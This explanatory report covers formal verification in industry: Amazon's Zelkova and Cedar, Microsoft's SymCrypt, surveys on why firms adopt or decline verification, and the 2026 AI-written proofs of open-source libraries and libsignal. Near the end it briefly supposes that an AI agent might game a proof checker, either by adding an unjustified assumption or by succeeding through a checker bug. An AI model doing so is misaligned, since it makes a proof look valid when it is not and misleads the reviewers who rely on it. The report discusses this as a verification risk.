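Speed matters because Zelkova must check some policies before they take effect. *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote*, from Amazon Science, explains that when a customer attaches or changes a policy on a storage bucket, the security control S3 Block Public Access waits for Zelkova to determine whether the policy allows public access. If the solvers run out of time, Amazon treats the bucket as public and blocks access. This is the safe choice, but it can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing.

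A solver upgrade can therefore cause problems even if the new version is faster on average. When Amazon tried to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, the new solver answered some questions that CVC4 could not but timed out on others. After the developers fixed one cause, cvc5 still took twice as long on many easy questions, and Amazon kept both solvers. SPARK users have the same problem when a new prover fails to reproduce old proofs.

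Amazon also had to define "public" precisely enough for a solver. The basic idea, according to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024), is that a policy should grant access only to a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. If a policy lists internet addresses, Zelkova classifies it as public when the number of allowed addresses exceeds a threshold. The check takes under three seconds for 99.999 percent of the policies evaluated.

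A proof about the formula is useful only if AWS's authorization engine interprets policies the same way. Amazon later rewrote that engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and compiled it to readable Java. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that the team compared the specification with the system's behaviour on 10^15 production samples.

### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

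Cedar is an open-source language for writing an application's access rules, such as who may open a shared to-do list. Its engine allows or denies each request, so a bug in the engine could affect every application that uses it. Amazon designed the language so that questions about the rules translate exactly into formulas that solvers can decide, as *Cedar* (2024) describes.

The Cedar team wrote a short model in Lean, proved properties of the model, and tested whether the production Rust code behaves the same way. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team did not prove the production code itself. The team could have written Cedar in Lean and compiled it to C, but few programmers know Lean, and debugging would have meant reading generated C code. It could also have proved the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's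 standard library.

The central decision in the model amounts to this:

```
if  some permit policy matches  and  no forbid policy matches
then  allow
else  deny
```

The team proved, for example, that the order of the policies never affects the result. The hardest proof was about the validator, which checks policies before use. This proof shows that a policy the validator accepts can never cause a type error, such as trying to test whether one user is "less than" another.

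| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Production Rust (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

Cedar's proofs average 3.4 lines per line of model, with almost nine for the validator and less than half a line for the evaluator and authorizer. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in about three minutes. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect and an AWS employee, reports in *Lean* that the validator proof took 18 person-days. That is far less work than seL4's proof took, but seL4's proof covers the C code, whereas Cedar's covers only the model.

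To check that the two versions agree, the team runs both on randomly generated policies, data and requests and compares the answers. Purely random policies mostly refer to things that do not exist, so they test little except error handling. The generator therefore first creates a description of an application and then policies that fit it. In 2024 each test target ran for six hours a day. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million comparisons a night.

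### Which bugs the Cedar team found and missed

The proof work revealed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs, which are so rare that the random tests missed them.

Testing found another 21 bugs. Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model revealed ten of them. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses with octal numbers and the model did not. This matters for access rules because 010.0.0.1 means 8.0.0.1 if the first number is octal, but a reader may take it for 10.0.0.1. Sometimes the model was wrong, for example when it rejected the valid IPv6 address `::`, so the comparison also tests the specification.

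Tests of the Rust code alone found the other eleven bugs. One such test checks that printing a policy and reading it back produces the same policy. These tests are the main safeguard for the parser, which has no Lean model.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. The most worrying was an error in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operation that determines whether a user belongs to a group. Such an error could wrongly grant or refuse access even if every proof about the model is correct.

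The Cedar team at AWS saves useful random inputs and reruns them in continuous integration, so developers often see an error before they merge a change. AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if it passes verification. Microsoft has used a similar approach for its Confidential Consortium Framework. Bernardi and colleagues report that linking a formal specification to the framework's C++ code in continuous integration revealed six subtle bugs before release.

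### SymCrypt: proving the Rust code itself

Microsoft proves its Rust code directly, an option that Cedar's team had rejected. SymCrypt provides cryptography for Windows and Azure, and Microsoft is writing new algorithms for it in Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) gives two main reasons for the proofs: small mistakes in cryptographic code can have serious consequences, and the fastest code looks so different from the published standard that tests and audits are not enough. Microsoft also wanted a method that let its programmers keep writing ordinary, fast Rust.

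The first public release contains complete proofs for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both are already in preview versions of Windows. Microsoft is extending the method to other algorithms, including the encryption algorithm AES-GCM.

The work has three steps:

1. **Write the standard in Lean.** The Lean version follows the published text closely so that reviewers can compare them line by line. It is also executable, so engineers can run it on official test data.
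2. **Translate the Rust code into Lean.** A tool called Aeneas does this automatically.
3. **Prove that they agree.** The theorem states that for every valid input, the translated code returns the result that the standard requires.

One part of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, repeatedly updates pairs of numbers in an array of 256. With a constant z that changes during the calculation, each update replaces the pair (x, y) with

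(x + z·y, x − z·y), modulo 3329.

The Rust function changes the array in place. Aeneas translates it into a Lean function that takes one array and returns either a new array or an error. This works because Rust's pointer rule, which SPARK shares, normally rules out hidden changes to the array.

The possible error matters in the translation. The array holds 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535, but z·y can be as large as 3328², or about 11 million, so doing this multiplication in 16 bits could overflow. The proof must show that such errors can't happen and that the final numbers are right.

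SymCrypt also has versions optimised for different processors. Microsoft's tools compile the code once for each type of processor and merge the resulting Lean models, so a single theorem can cover the portable and optimised versions.

### How SymCrypt's proofs follow rewrites

When the Rust code changes, Microsoft can regenerate the Lean model and rerun the proofs. If a proof fails, either the proof needs an update or the new code is wrong. Automatically generated web pages show developers what each theorem guarantees and assumes, so they can spot a weak specification without reading Lean.

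AI agents help to draft the Lean versions of standards, write proofs and repair them after a rewrite, without needing to change the Rust code. Lean rejects invalid proofs but cannot detect a weak specification, and neither can the provers in Ochem's SPARK repair. People therefore review the specifications and the final theorems.

Microsoft writes that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months. De Moura quotes Son Ho, a member of the SymCrypt team, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it". Microsoft has not published figures for hours, computing time, bugs found or how often a rewrite breaks a proof, so readers cannot test these claims.

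*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) provides some outside evidence from a smaller project, which used Aeneas and a similar translator on cryptographic code for Ethereum, a blockchain network. In February 2026 an AI prover completed the proofs of two of the project's theorems about a short function. AI did well on routine steps, but people still had to find the loop invariants and design the specifications. The sample is tiny, and AI has improved since then. The team sometimes had to rewrite a function in a simpler form before the tools could translate it, whereas Microsoft says it verifies code exactly as its engineers write it.

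SymCrypt's proofs still take the following for granted:

- **The Lean specifications.** These must match the published standards.
- **The translation from Rust to Lean.** A bug in Aeneas could make the Lean model differ from the real program.
- **The rest of the compiler and the hardware.** Aeneas works from an intermediate form of the program, so the proof does not cover the final machine code.
- **Models of low-level operations.** Engineers write and review small Lean descriptions of some processor instructions and of code that handles raw pointers.

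Like the proofs of seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine, the theorems do not rule out leaks through timing.

### What outsiders can check

Amazon and Microsoft have published much of this work, but the figures on speed and cost are mostly their own:

| System | Published material | Claims that rest on the company or its contractor |
|---|---|---|
| s2n | Code, specifications and proof scripts | Months of work |
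| Zelkova | Description of how policies become formulas | Number of calls and response times |
| Cedar | Rust code, Lean models, proofs and test setup | 18 person-days and 100 million nightly tests |
| SymCrypt | Code, specifications and proofs for SHA-3 and ML-KEM | Time saved by AI agents |

AWS also published proofs for a library of basic C functions and runs them in continuous integration. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), a paper from outside AWS, adapted these proofs to two other verification tools. This was possible partly because AWS had written the specifications in C, which many tools can read.

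## Why firms adopt formal verification or decline it

Most software companies do not prove their code correct, and researchers have been asking why since the early 1990s. They have mostly surveyed people who already use formal methods, so they have learned more about the difficulties of the work than about why other firms never start.

### What users reported in 2009

Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience*, collected data on 62 industrial projects, which they found through publications, mailing lists and their own contacts. People who had worked on the projects filled in questionnaires for 56 of them. One question was how formal methods had affected time, cost and quality:

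| | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

No participant in the review disagreed that the use of formal methods had been a success. Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues expected this bias, since people who saw no value in the methods were less likely to take part. Their short report, *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, warns that the review is "not a statistical survey" and cannot support general conclusions.

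The cost figures are especially weak. An earlier draft, *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), covered 54 projects, of which only 4 percent reported lower costs and 6 percent reported higher ones. Adding eight projects could not have raised the share with lower costs to 37 percent, so the team must also have gathered new answers or counted the old ones differently. Some answers were guesses. One respondent thought design had taken about 10 percent more effort than usual and that maintenance costs had fallen drastically, but based the maintenance claim on assumed fault rates.

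Two of the projects that Woodcock and his co-authors describe offer better evidence because each allowed a comparison. In 1986 the chip maker Inmos began developing a floating-point unit in the usual way. When it saw how much testing this would take, it started a formal development in parallel. The formal version was ready at least three months sooner, and Inmos estimated that each month's delay would cost $1 million. Users later found two bugs in the unit's microcode, the low-level program that controls the chip. Both arose after the verified step, one from a translation program and the other from a manual optimisation.

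At the avionics company Rockwell Collins, proving the microcode of the AAMP5 processor correct took more than 300 hours per instruction, partly because the engineers were learning the tool and had to build a library of supporting theories. On the next processor, they already knew the tool and could reuse the library, and the time per instruction fell by almost a factor of ten. But they proved only 54 of the 80 instructions, and their techniques began to fail on the more complex ones.

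A firm that judges formal verification by a pilot project sees it at its most expensive. Three quarters of the respondents in the 2009 survey said they would use similar methods again, yet Bicarregui and colleagues found very few published accounts of a second use.

### What helps and hinders deductive verification

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. They asked each person to describe a success and a failure, and then asked how verification fitted into development and what kept it from spreading. These were some of the most common themes:

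| Theme | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| How critical the software is decides whether verification is useful | 22 |
| Verification requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automatic tools are too slow | 16 |
| It is hard to communicate with people outside the field | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Verification only works with well-defined requirements | 11 |
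| Costs may outweigh benefits | 10 |

Twenty-one of the 30 interviewees worked in academia or the public sector, and 17 helped develop tools they used. Almost all had a stake in verification, which makes their complaints more credible than their praise. All but three of the interviews dealt at least partly with industrial projects.

The researchers identify four success factors, the first of which is to concentrate on the most critical components. This limits the work, but unproved code may break the preconditions on which the proof relies. Eight interviewees described the boundaries between proved and unproved code as a major difficulty.

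Verification is also more likely to succeed when it starts early, because programmers can then structure the code to make the proof easier. But early code changes often, and each change can break a proof, so several interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing. Brugger and her co-authors acknowledge this conflict and recommend starting early but keeping the design stable.

The remaining factors are mature tools and a good fit with how programmers already work. One interviewee's colleagues rejected code that a verification tool had generated because it didn't look like code a person would write. Eleven interviewees ran their proofs in continuous integration, as Amazon does, and found it very useful.

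The first of the five barriers the researchers list is that verification often fails a cost-benefit test. Only ten interviewees raised this directly, but the other barriers largely explain the cost. A firm has to hire or train specialists, write specifications and annotations, work out why a prover has failed, and repair proofs when the code changes. Some interviewees found writing the specification harder than completing the proof.

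The benefits are also hard to price because they are mostly failures that never happen. Altran UK's engineers gave a similar explanation for why SPARK remained niche. Bicarregui and colleagues suggested that tool developers would do better to show how verification reduces project risk than to argue that it saves money.

Maintenance is a more serious barrier for some proofs than for others. Most code changes don't break Amazon's s2n proofs, but interviewees who used automatic provers complained that a small change to a definition could break unrelated proofs.

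### Satisfied customers and selected testimonies

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) was meant to cover adoption across the software industry, but its evidence comes from seven users of one tool, Dezyne. Verum, the tool's vendor, chose the candidates and employs one of the authors. The researchers warn that letting Verum choose may have excluded less enthusiastic users.

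Dezyne is a language for designing embedded software as components with precisely defined interfaces. It uses model checking to look for errors such as deadlocks, in which components wait for each other forever, and then generates C or C++ code. In a small cruise control example, Dezyne proves within seconds that the system never drives the throttle while the driver is using the pedals.

The seven users reported spending less time looking for defects and more on design. When a component was too large to verify, they split it, and one user could then check the parts in minutes. All seven found it difficult to express complex algorithms. Five thought engineers could assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, but only 42 percent of the more than 130 experts in an earlier survey agreed. With only seven users, the comparison is only a hint that people who use a tool at work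 see it as less essential than researchers who study such tools.

Ter Beek and colleagues collected testimonies from industry to support their case for teaching formal methods at universities. They chose the contributors, some of whom are co-authors. The testimonies can show what the companies hoped to gain but not how often such projects fail. Roderick Chapman, by then at Amazon Web Services, wrote that proofs build customers' trust because they hold for every user and configuration. Ivo ter Horst of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, wrote that its software must send the hardware unambiguous instructions in every situation. ASML therefore models the machines' behaviour, checks the models and generates code from them.

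### Whether engineers at Bosch understand a failed check

A verification tool is of little use if engineers can't tell why a check failed. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues studied this problem at Bosch, the German car parts supplier, in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). They surveyed 41 Bosch automotive engineers, all with some knowledge of formal methods, and ran an experiment with 13.

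The checks concerned requirements that engineers divide among the parts of a system. Suppose a steering system must respond within 100 milliseconds, and its designers allow 60 milliseconds for the sensor and 60 for the motor. Each part can meet its own limit while the system misses the deadline. A model checker can find this inconsistency, but it reports it as a violated formula and a long list of states and variable values.

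The engineers surveyed had difficulty reading formal notation and identifying inconsistent requirements. Most still thought formal verification could make systems safer and that they would use it more if the notation were easier to understand.

In the experiment, the 13 engineers first analysed an airbag system using the model checker's raw output. They then watched a video about a tool the researchers had developed, which names the faulty components, states the conflicting requirements in nearly ordinary language and highlights the relevant values. They used the tool to analyse a power steering system, and most said its explanations made errors easier and quicker to understand.

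But the study had no control group, and the engineers all saw the raw output first and the explanations second, on different systems. Practice or an easier second example could account for some of the improvement. The engineers also worked remotely and reported their own times. The study is better evidence that raw counterexamples are hard to read than of how much this tool helps.

### Which explanations rest on more than opinion

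Regulation can lead firms to adopt formal verification if a standard requires proof, but few standards do. Certification standards applied to only 30 percent of the projects in the 2009 survey. Developers can also choose to meet a standard that requires proof because failure would be expensive. In the 1990s, the British bank NatWest and its software house developed Mondex, an electronic cash card. They chose to certify it at the highest level of a European security standard, which required a formal proof, because anyone who broke the card's security could have counterfeited money. The 200-page proof revealed a security flaw, which they fixed.

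**The cost of failure** also explains adoption by companies with no regulator to satisfy. Huisman and colleagues give it as Facebook's reason for using Infer, and report that Amazon began checking its designs with the specification language TLA+ in 2011 to meet contractual obligations. This explanation is consistent with where companies use proof, such as flight control, encryption and the isolation of virtual machines. But many companies that face expensive failures do not use proof, so the cost of failure better explains which code companies verify than whether they verify any.

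A lack of skills is among the obstacles to formal verification that survey respondents name most often. The 216 people who answered an online survey by Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) named it as one of the toughest challenges, along with scaling the methods to large systems. According to Chiari and colleagues, only 11 percent of these respondents were purely practitioners, and at most 2 percent of those invited had replied. Garavel (2020) warned that university courses in formal methods were shrinking and that companies were moving engineers with this expertise to artificial intelligence.

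Project records suggest that the skills needed for formal verification depend on the task. Interns at Microsoft could write driver rules, and Thales engineers new to formal methods could prove safety properties. In both cases, specialists had built the tools and were available to help, so a company may need only a few experts to support many users.

**Tool quality and fit with existing work** are the factors in adoption with the best behavioural evidence. Measurements at Facebook showed that programmers acted on most of Infer's alarms only once the alarms appeared during code review. However, Infer is a bug finder, and a proof tool requires more of its users.

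The lack of a precise specification may explain much of why some firms adopt formal verification and others don't, though surveys give it less attention than other factors. Many successful projects had a specification that was easy to obtain, such as the rules of the C language for Astrée or the published standards for SymCrypt, but Microsoft's driver rules took years to write. Ordinary business software rarely has a precise standard to start from. The evidence is incomplete because companies seldom publish accounts of projects they abandoned for lack of a clear specification.

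### Why Jane Street changed its mind

Yaron Minsky wrote in *Formal methods and the future of programming* (June 2026) that he had been telling people for 25 years that his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, was not interested in formal methods. By then, the firm was building a team to work on them.

Jane Street had considered formal methods too expensive even for its most critical software, except in special cases such as hardware design. Minsky cited seL4 as an example of the expense, but his figure of 25 person-years for verifying it also included design and programming.

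He gave three reasons for the change, all connected with AI agents that write code:

- **Proofs cost less.** Agents can do much of the tedious work and know the technical details of proof tools, so more programmers can use them.
- **Review has become the bottleneck.** Agents produce useful code quickly, but it is often overcomplicated and contains odd bugs, and people spend a lot of time checking it. Proofs could take over some of that work.
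- **Agents work better with feedback.** A failed proof, like a failed test, tells an agent that something is wrong, and a proof covers cases that tests miss.

Minsky's evidence for the last two reasons is Jane Street's experience with types, a limited kind of specification that a compiler checks. The firm develops OxCaml, its own version of the programming language OCaml. If OxCaml's type system rules out data races, an agent cannot introduce one unless it uses a feature that bypasses the types, and the firm can track and restrict those features.

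Minsky's post is also a recruitment notice for a team that barely existed yet. He says that models still need human guidance on complex proofs. The post shows that a sceptical company under no regulatory pressure now expects formal verification to be worthwhile, but it contains no measurements of cost or time saved to test that expectation.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) had made a similar argument six months earlier in *Prediction*. He expected AI to make verification much cheaper and thought the main obstacle would soon be cultural, because people would have to realise the methods had become practical. If he is right, Jane Street is an unusually easy place to start using them. Minsky says its programmers complain when promised type-system features take too long, whereas elsewhere the hard part is persuading anyone to use such ideas.

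Even if proofs took less work, programmers would still have to state what their code should do, which some of Brugger's interviewees considered the harder task. Jane Street is considering, among other options, building specifications into OxCaml's type system, so that its programmers could write them in the language they already use.

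## How AI laboratories proved other people's software in 2026

In autumn 2026, two AI laboratories published machine-written proofs about software that other people had built, and they handled the problem of specification differently. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem proved that 123 open-source libraries do not crash, a property that needs little description. Google DeepMind proved detailed security properties of one library, libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. Both teams worked on compiled machine code, and their proofs are far too long for a person to read.

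### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives security as the reason for the first project. The team argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Dino Distefano, a co-author, had earlier helped create Infer, Facebook's bug finder.

The team took its specifications from fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects, using short test functions written for each project. For an image library, one might look like this:

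```
test(data, size):
    image = decode(data, size)
    if image is not null:
        free(image)
```

The fuzzer calls `test` repeatedly with new data. The function contains no expected result, so it can reveal a crash but not a wrongly decoded image.

Claude translated such tests into formal specifications. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, each proof then had to show that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail:

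∀ data · size(data) ≤ 64 MB ⇒ test(data) does not crash

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs. The number of different 64 MB files has more than 160 million digits.

This approach avoids much of the work that made Microsoft's driver rules so slow to write. The fuzz tests already specified which functions to call and how to call them, and "does not crash" means much the same for every library. Astrée's users avoid writing specifications for a similar reason. But the proofs do not cover functions that no fuzz test reaches. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, the project covered 239 entry points, the functions where the tests begin.

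### Why proofs about machine code are so long

The team compiled the programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Claude wrote proofs about the resulting instructions. The developers did not have to rewrite their code in a language designed for verification. The proofs also do not rely on the compiler being correct, because they cover the instructions it produced. Microsoft's proofs for SymCrypt, in contrast, cover only an intermediate form of the program.

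The drawback is that machine code no longer contains variable names, types or the limits of arrays. This loop adds up the bytes of an array:

```
loop:  lbu   t0, 0(a0)      // load the byte at address a0
       add   a2, a2, t0     // add it to the sum in a2
       addi  a0, a0, 1      // go to the next address
       bne   a0, a1, loop   // repeat unless a0 equals a1
```

Suppose the array starts at address s and has n bytes, so that a0 starts at s and a1 is s + n. The load is safe if the loop invariant, s ≤ a0 < s + n, holds at the start of every pass. If n is at least 1, it holds at first because a0 = s. Each pass adds 1 to a0, which can then be at most s + n, and the loop repeats only if a0 differs from s + n, so the invariant holds again at the start of the next pass.

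If n is 0, the first pass reads a byte outside the array and moves a0 past a1. The loop stops only when the two addresses match, so it continues through memory outside the array. So the proof must also show that no caller passes an empty array.

Claude had to find and prove facts like these for whole programs. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction, and a line of C often compiles to several instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same figure as OpenNET.

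### The bugs that Claude found

An attempt at a proof can reveal a bug even if it fails. In the example above, no proof can succeed if a caller may pass an empty array, and the attempt leads directly to the input that causes the trouble. While building its proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It wrote fixes and then proved the corrected programs. These are some of the examples that РБК-Украина and OpenNET report:

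- A counter in a decompression routine could drop below its minimum, which could make the program write outside the permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only if it had more than 2 GB of memory.
- A program read outside the permitted range after a certain sequence of operations on open files.
- libexpat, a popular parser for the text format XML, had a buffer overflow that now has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
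- A logic error let someone bypass a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows most clearly what proof adds. Fuzzers usually try small inputs because they can run more of them per second, so they could easily have missed this bug for years. The bug is also at the edge of what Claude proved, so a similar bug that needed a 100 MB input would still be there.

The total of "hundreds of bugs" is hard to judge because it includes both vulnerabilities in widely used software and faults that few users would ever trigger. It is still good evidence that the proofs covered something the fuzz tests had not.

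### What a program that never crashes can still do

A decoder that returned a blank image for every file would satisfy the no-crash specification. The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded, statically linked programs (those with all their library code in one file) running on a model of Linux rather than Linux itself. The proofs therefore do not rule out errors from interacting threads, code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware.

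Proofs also depend on the processor. A RISC-V processor that divides by zero returns a fixed value and carries on, whereas an Intel processor raises an error that normally ends the program. A proof that a library never crashes on RISC-V therefore does not by itself show that it is safe on a PC. The same restriction applies to seL4's check on its compiled kernel.

Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for a subset of Python, and used the tool Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves.

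CPython has no official formal specification, so the second result depends on whether that description is right. The team tested the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Amazon's Cedar team used random comparisons similarly.

### What Signal's encryption is supposed to guarantee

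The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. A serious error in it might not cause a crash, so DeepMind had to specify what an attacker must not be able to learn or do. Libnanews' *Signal* describes the two parts of the protocol that the proofs cover. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during the conversation.

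In simplified form, each phone stores a chain key C and uses two one-way functions, F and G, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

message key Mₙ = F(Cₙ)

next chain key Cₙ₊₁ = G(Cₙ)

The phone deletes each chain key after using it. A thief who copies C₅ can compute the keys for message 5 and later messages. To read message 4 he would need C₄, which he could only get by running G backwards.

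The phones also exchange fresh random values from time to time and mix the resulting secret into the chain. A thief who copied C₅ but doesn't know the new secret can't read the messages that follow. The protocol can't protect against a thief who still has access to the phone, because he can copy the new secret too. The Triple Ratchet adds an exchange meant to resist quantum computers.

If a programmer wrote Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ by mistake, the app would not crash and users would notice nothing. But every message between two exchanges would have the same key, so one stolen key would reveal all those messages.

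### How AlphaProof Code built its proof

AlphaProof Code is DeepMind's system for coordinating AI agents on verification. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the work in these stages:

1. **Preparation.** Researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, working on proofs and coordinating the others.
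2. **A model of the machine.** Agents defined in Lean how the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design, change registers and memory, and how Linux runs a program.
3. **Specifications.** Researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical statements. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. **The protocol.** The agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol.
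5. **The compiled program.** Another 5.3 million lines connected that reasoning to the individual instructions of libsignal.
6. **Audit.** Agents went through the result and marked about 1 percent of it for people to examine.

Stages 4 and 5 resemble seL4's refinement proof. They also took most of the effort, since more than four fifths of the proof concerns the machine code.

The whole process took four weeks. If the 1 percent refers to the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to examine. At 100 lines an hour, this would take 650 hours, enough to occupy several experts for most of the month.

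Libnanews reports that the proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, about one for every 250 lines of proof. Readers must take these lines as correct because Lean cannot detect mistakes in them.

### What the Signal proof assumes

The proof represents each low-level cryptographic operation, such as encryption, by a contract and assumes that the operation does what the contract states. Some of these assumptions could be proved later, since Microsoft has already proved that its code for one hash function computes the right result. Any assumption that a cipher is secure would have to remain, because nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher is impossible to break.

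The PQXDH protocol protects the confidentiality of messages against a future quantum computer, but the two people using it still confirm each other's identity with older cryptography. Even a correct implementation would have this weakness, because it is in the protocol itself.

DeepMind verified a version of libsignal compiled for Linux on AArch64, with a small amount of supporting code. The result does not cover the Signal app, its users' phones or every way of building the library. ETV Bharat overstated the result when it wrote that the proofs reach "the exact code running on devices", because an iPhone build contains different machine code. Tom's Hardware overstated it further by concluding that "Signal is safe".

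A separate project, Signal Shot, is intended to verify Signal's Rust source code. According to de Moura, it will translate the code into Lean with Aeneas, the tool Microsoft uses for SymCrypt. A proof about source code could apply to many builds of the library, but users would have to trust the compiler.

### Two old bugs and no new ones

To test the specifications, DeepMind restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed in an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof, which might only mean that the agents had not searched hard enough. The s2n team also runs its proofs on deliberately broken code, but there the tool only has to reject the code.

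The test covered only two bugs, both of which the team already knew about. It shows that the specifications exclude those errors, but not how many unknown ones they would exclude. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. This is probably because the code was already good, as the Signal Foundation had formally verified some parts itself. DeepMind acknowledged that this earlier work sped up its own analysis, so a less carefully studied library could easily take longer than four weeks.

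DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri call this the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of "a widely deployed protocol like this". Whether that is true depends largely on what "like this" means, because Galois had already proved parts of Amazon's TLS library. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said earlier verification had focused on smaller portions of the code, and called the translation of live code into Lean theorems a major breakthrough. He knows the code well but has an interest in users trusting it.

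### The size and cost of machine-written proofs

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Cryptographic core of libsignal |
| Property | No crash on inputs of up to 64 MB | Confidentiality, authentication and protection before and after a temporary compromise |
| Origin of the specification | Existing fuzz tests, translated by Claude | Researchers and AI models, with expert review of every statement |
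| Machine code | RISC-V | AArch64 |
| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean |
| Length of proof | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| New bugs found | Hundreds | None |

The Anthropic project's proofs are much longer than those people write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark for proof assistants in 2005, has about 60,000 lines of Rocq. The Anthropic project produced 3,000 times as many. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler. These ratios are poor measures of difficulty, because an AI agent has little reason to be brief and can repeat a similar argument thousands of times.

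The length of a finished proof also understates the work behind it. When Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, several dozen agents wrote 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 11 days and proved at least 29,500 intermediate theorems, SiliconANGLE reports. That is about 203,000 tokens per theorem, so much of the output was probably reasoning and discarded attempts. Anthropic says the first attempts, which supplied only about 7 percent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines, failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

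DeepMind did the Signal work free of charge and did not disclose the cost. The work took four weeks of elapsed time, which we can't compare directly with the person-years spent on seL4 without knowing how many people and agents took part. Anthropic expects the cost of verifying critical components to fall considerably as models improve and teams reuse proofs.

Reuse is especially important for proofs about machine code because a new compiler version can change the instructions even if the source stays the same, and the proof may then need repair. Agents can adapt existing proofs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents helped move CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. That is much faster than the original development, but the agents started with a finished proof.

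### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Reading Anthropic's 180 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take more than five years. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq and Lean check each step using a kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from basic logical rules. Kleppmann argued that this checking makes AI well suited to writing proofs. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

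The kernel could contain an error. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, so checking a proof with more than one reduces the risk. This matters more when agents write the proofs, because they make so many attempts that one might succeed through a fault in the checker.

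An agent could also make a proof easier by adding an assumption. Lean and Rocq can list every assumption behind a theorem, so a reviewer doesn't have to search millions of lines for them. The reviewer still has to decide whether each assumption is true.

### Whether the specification is right

Several specialists welcomed this kind of work but warned against reading too much into it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote *The proof is in the spec* before either project appeared, in response to Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

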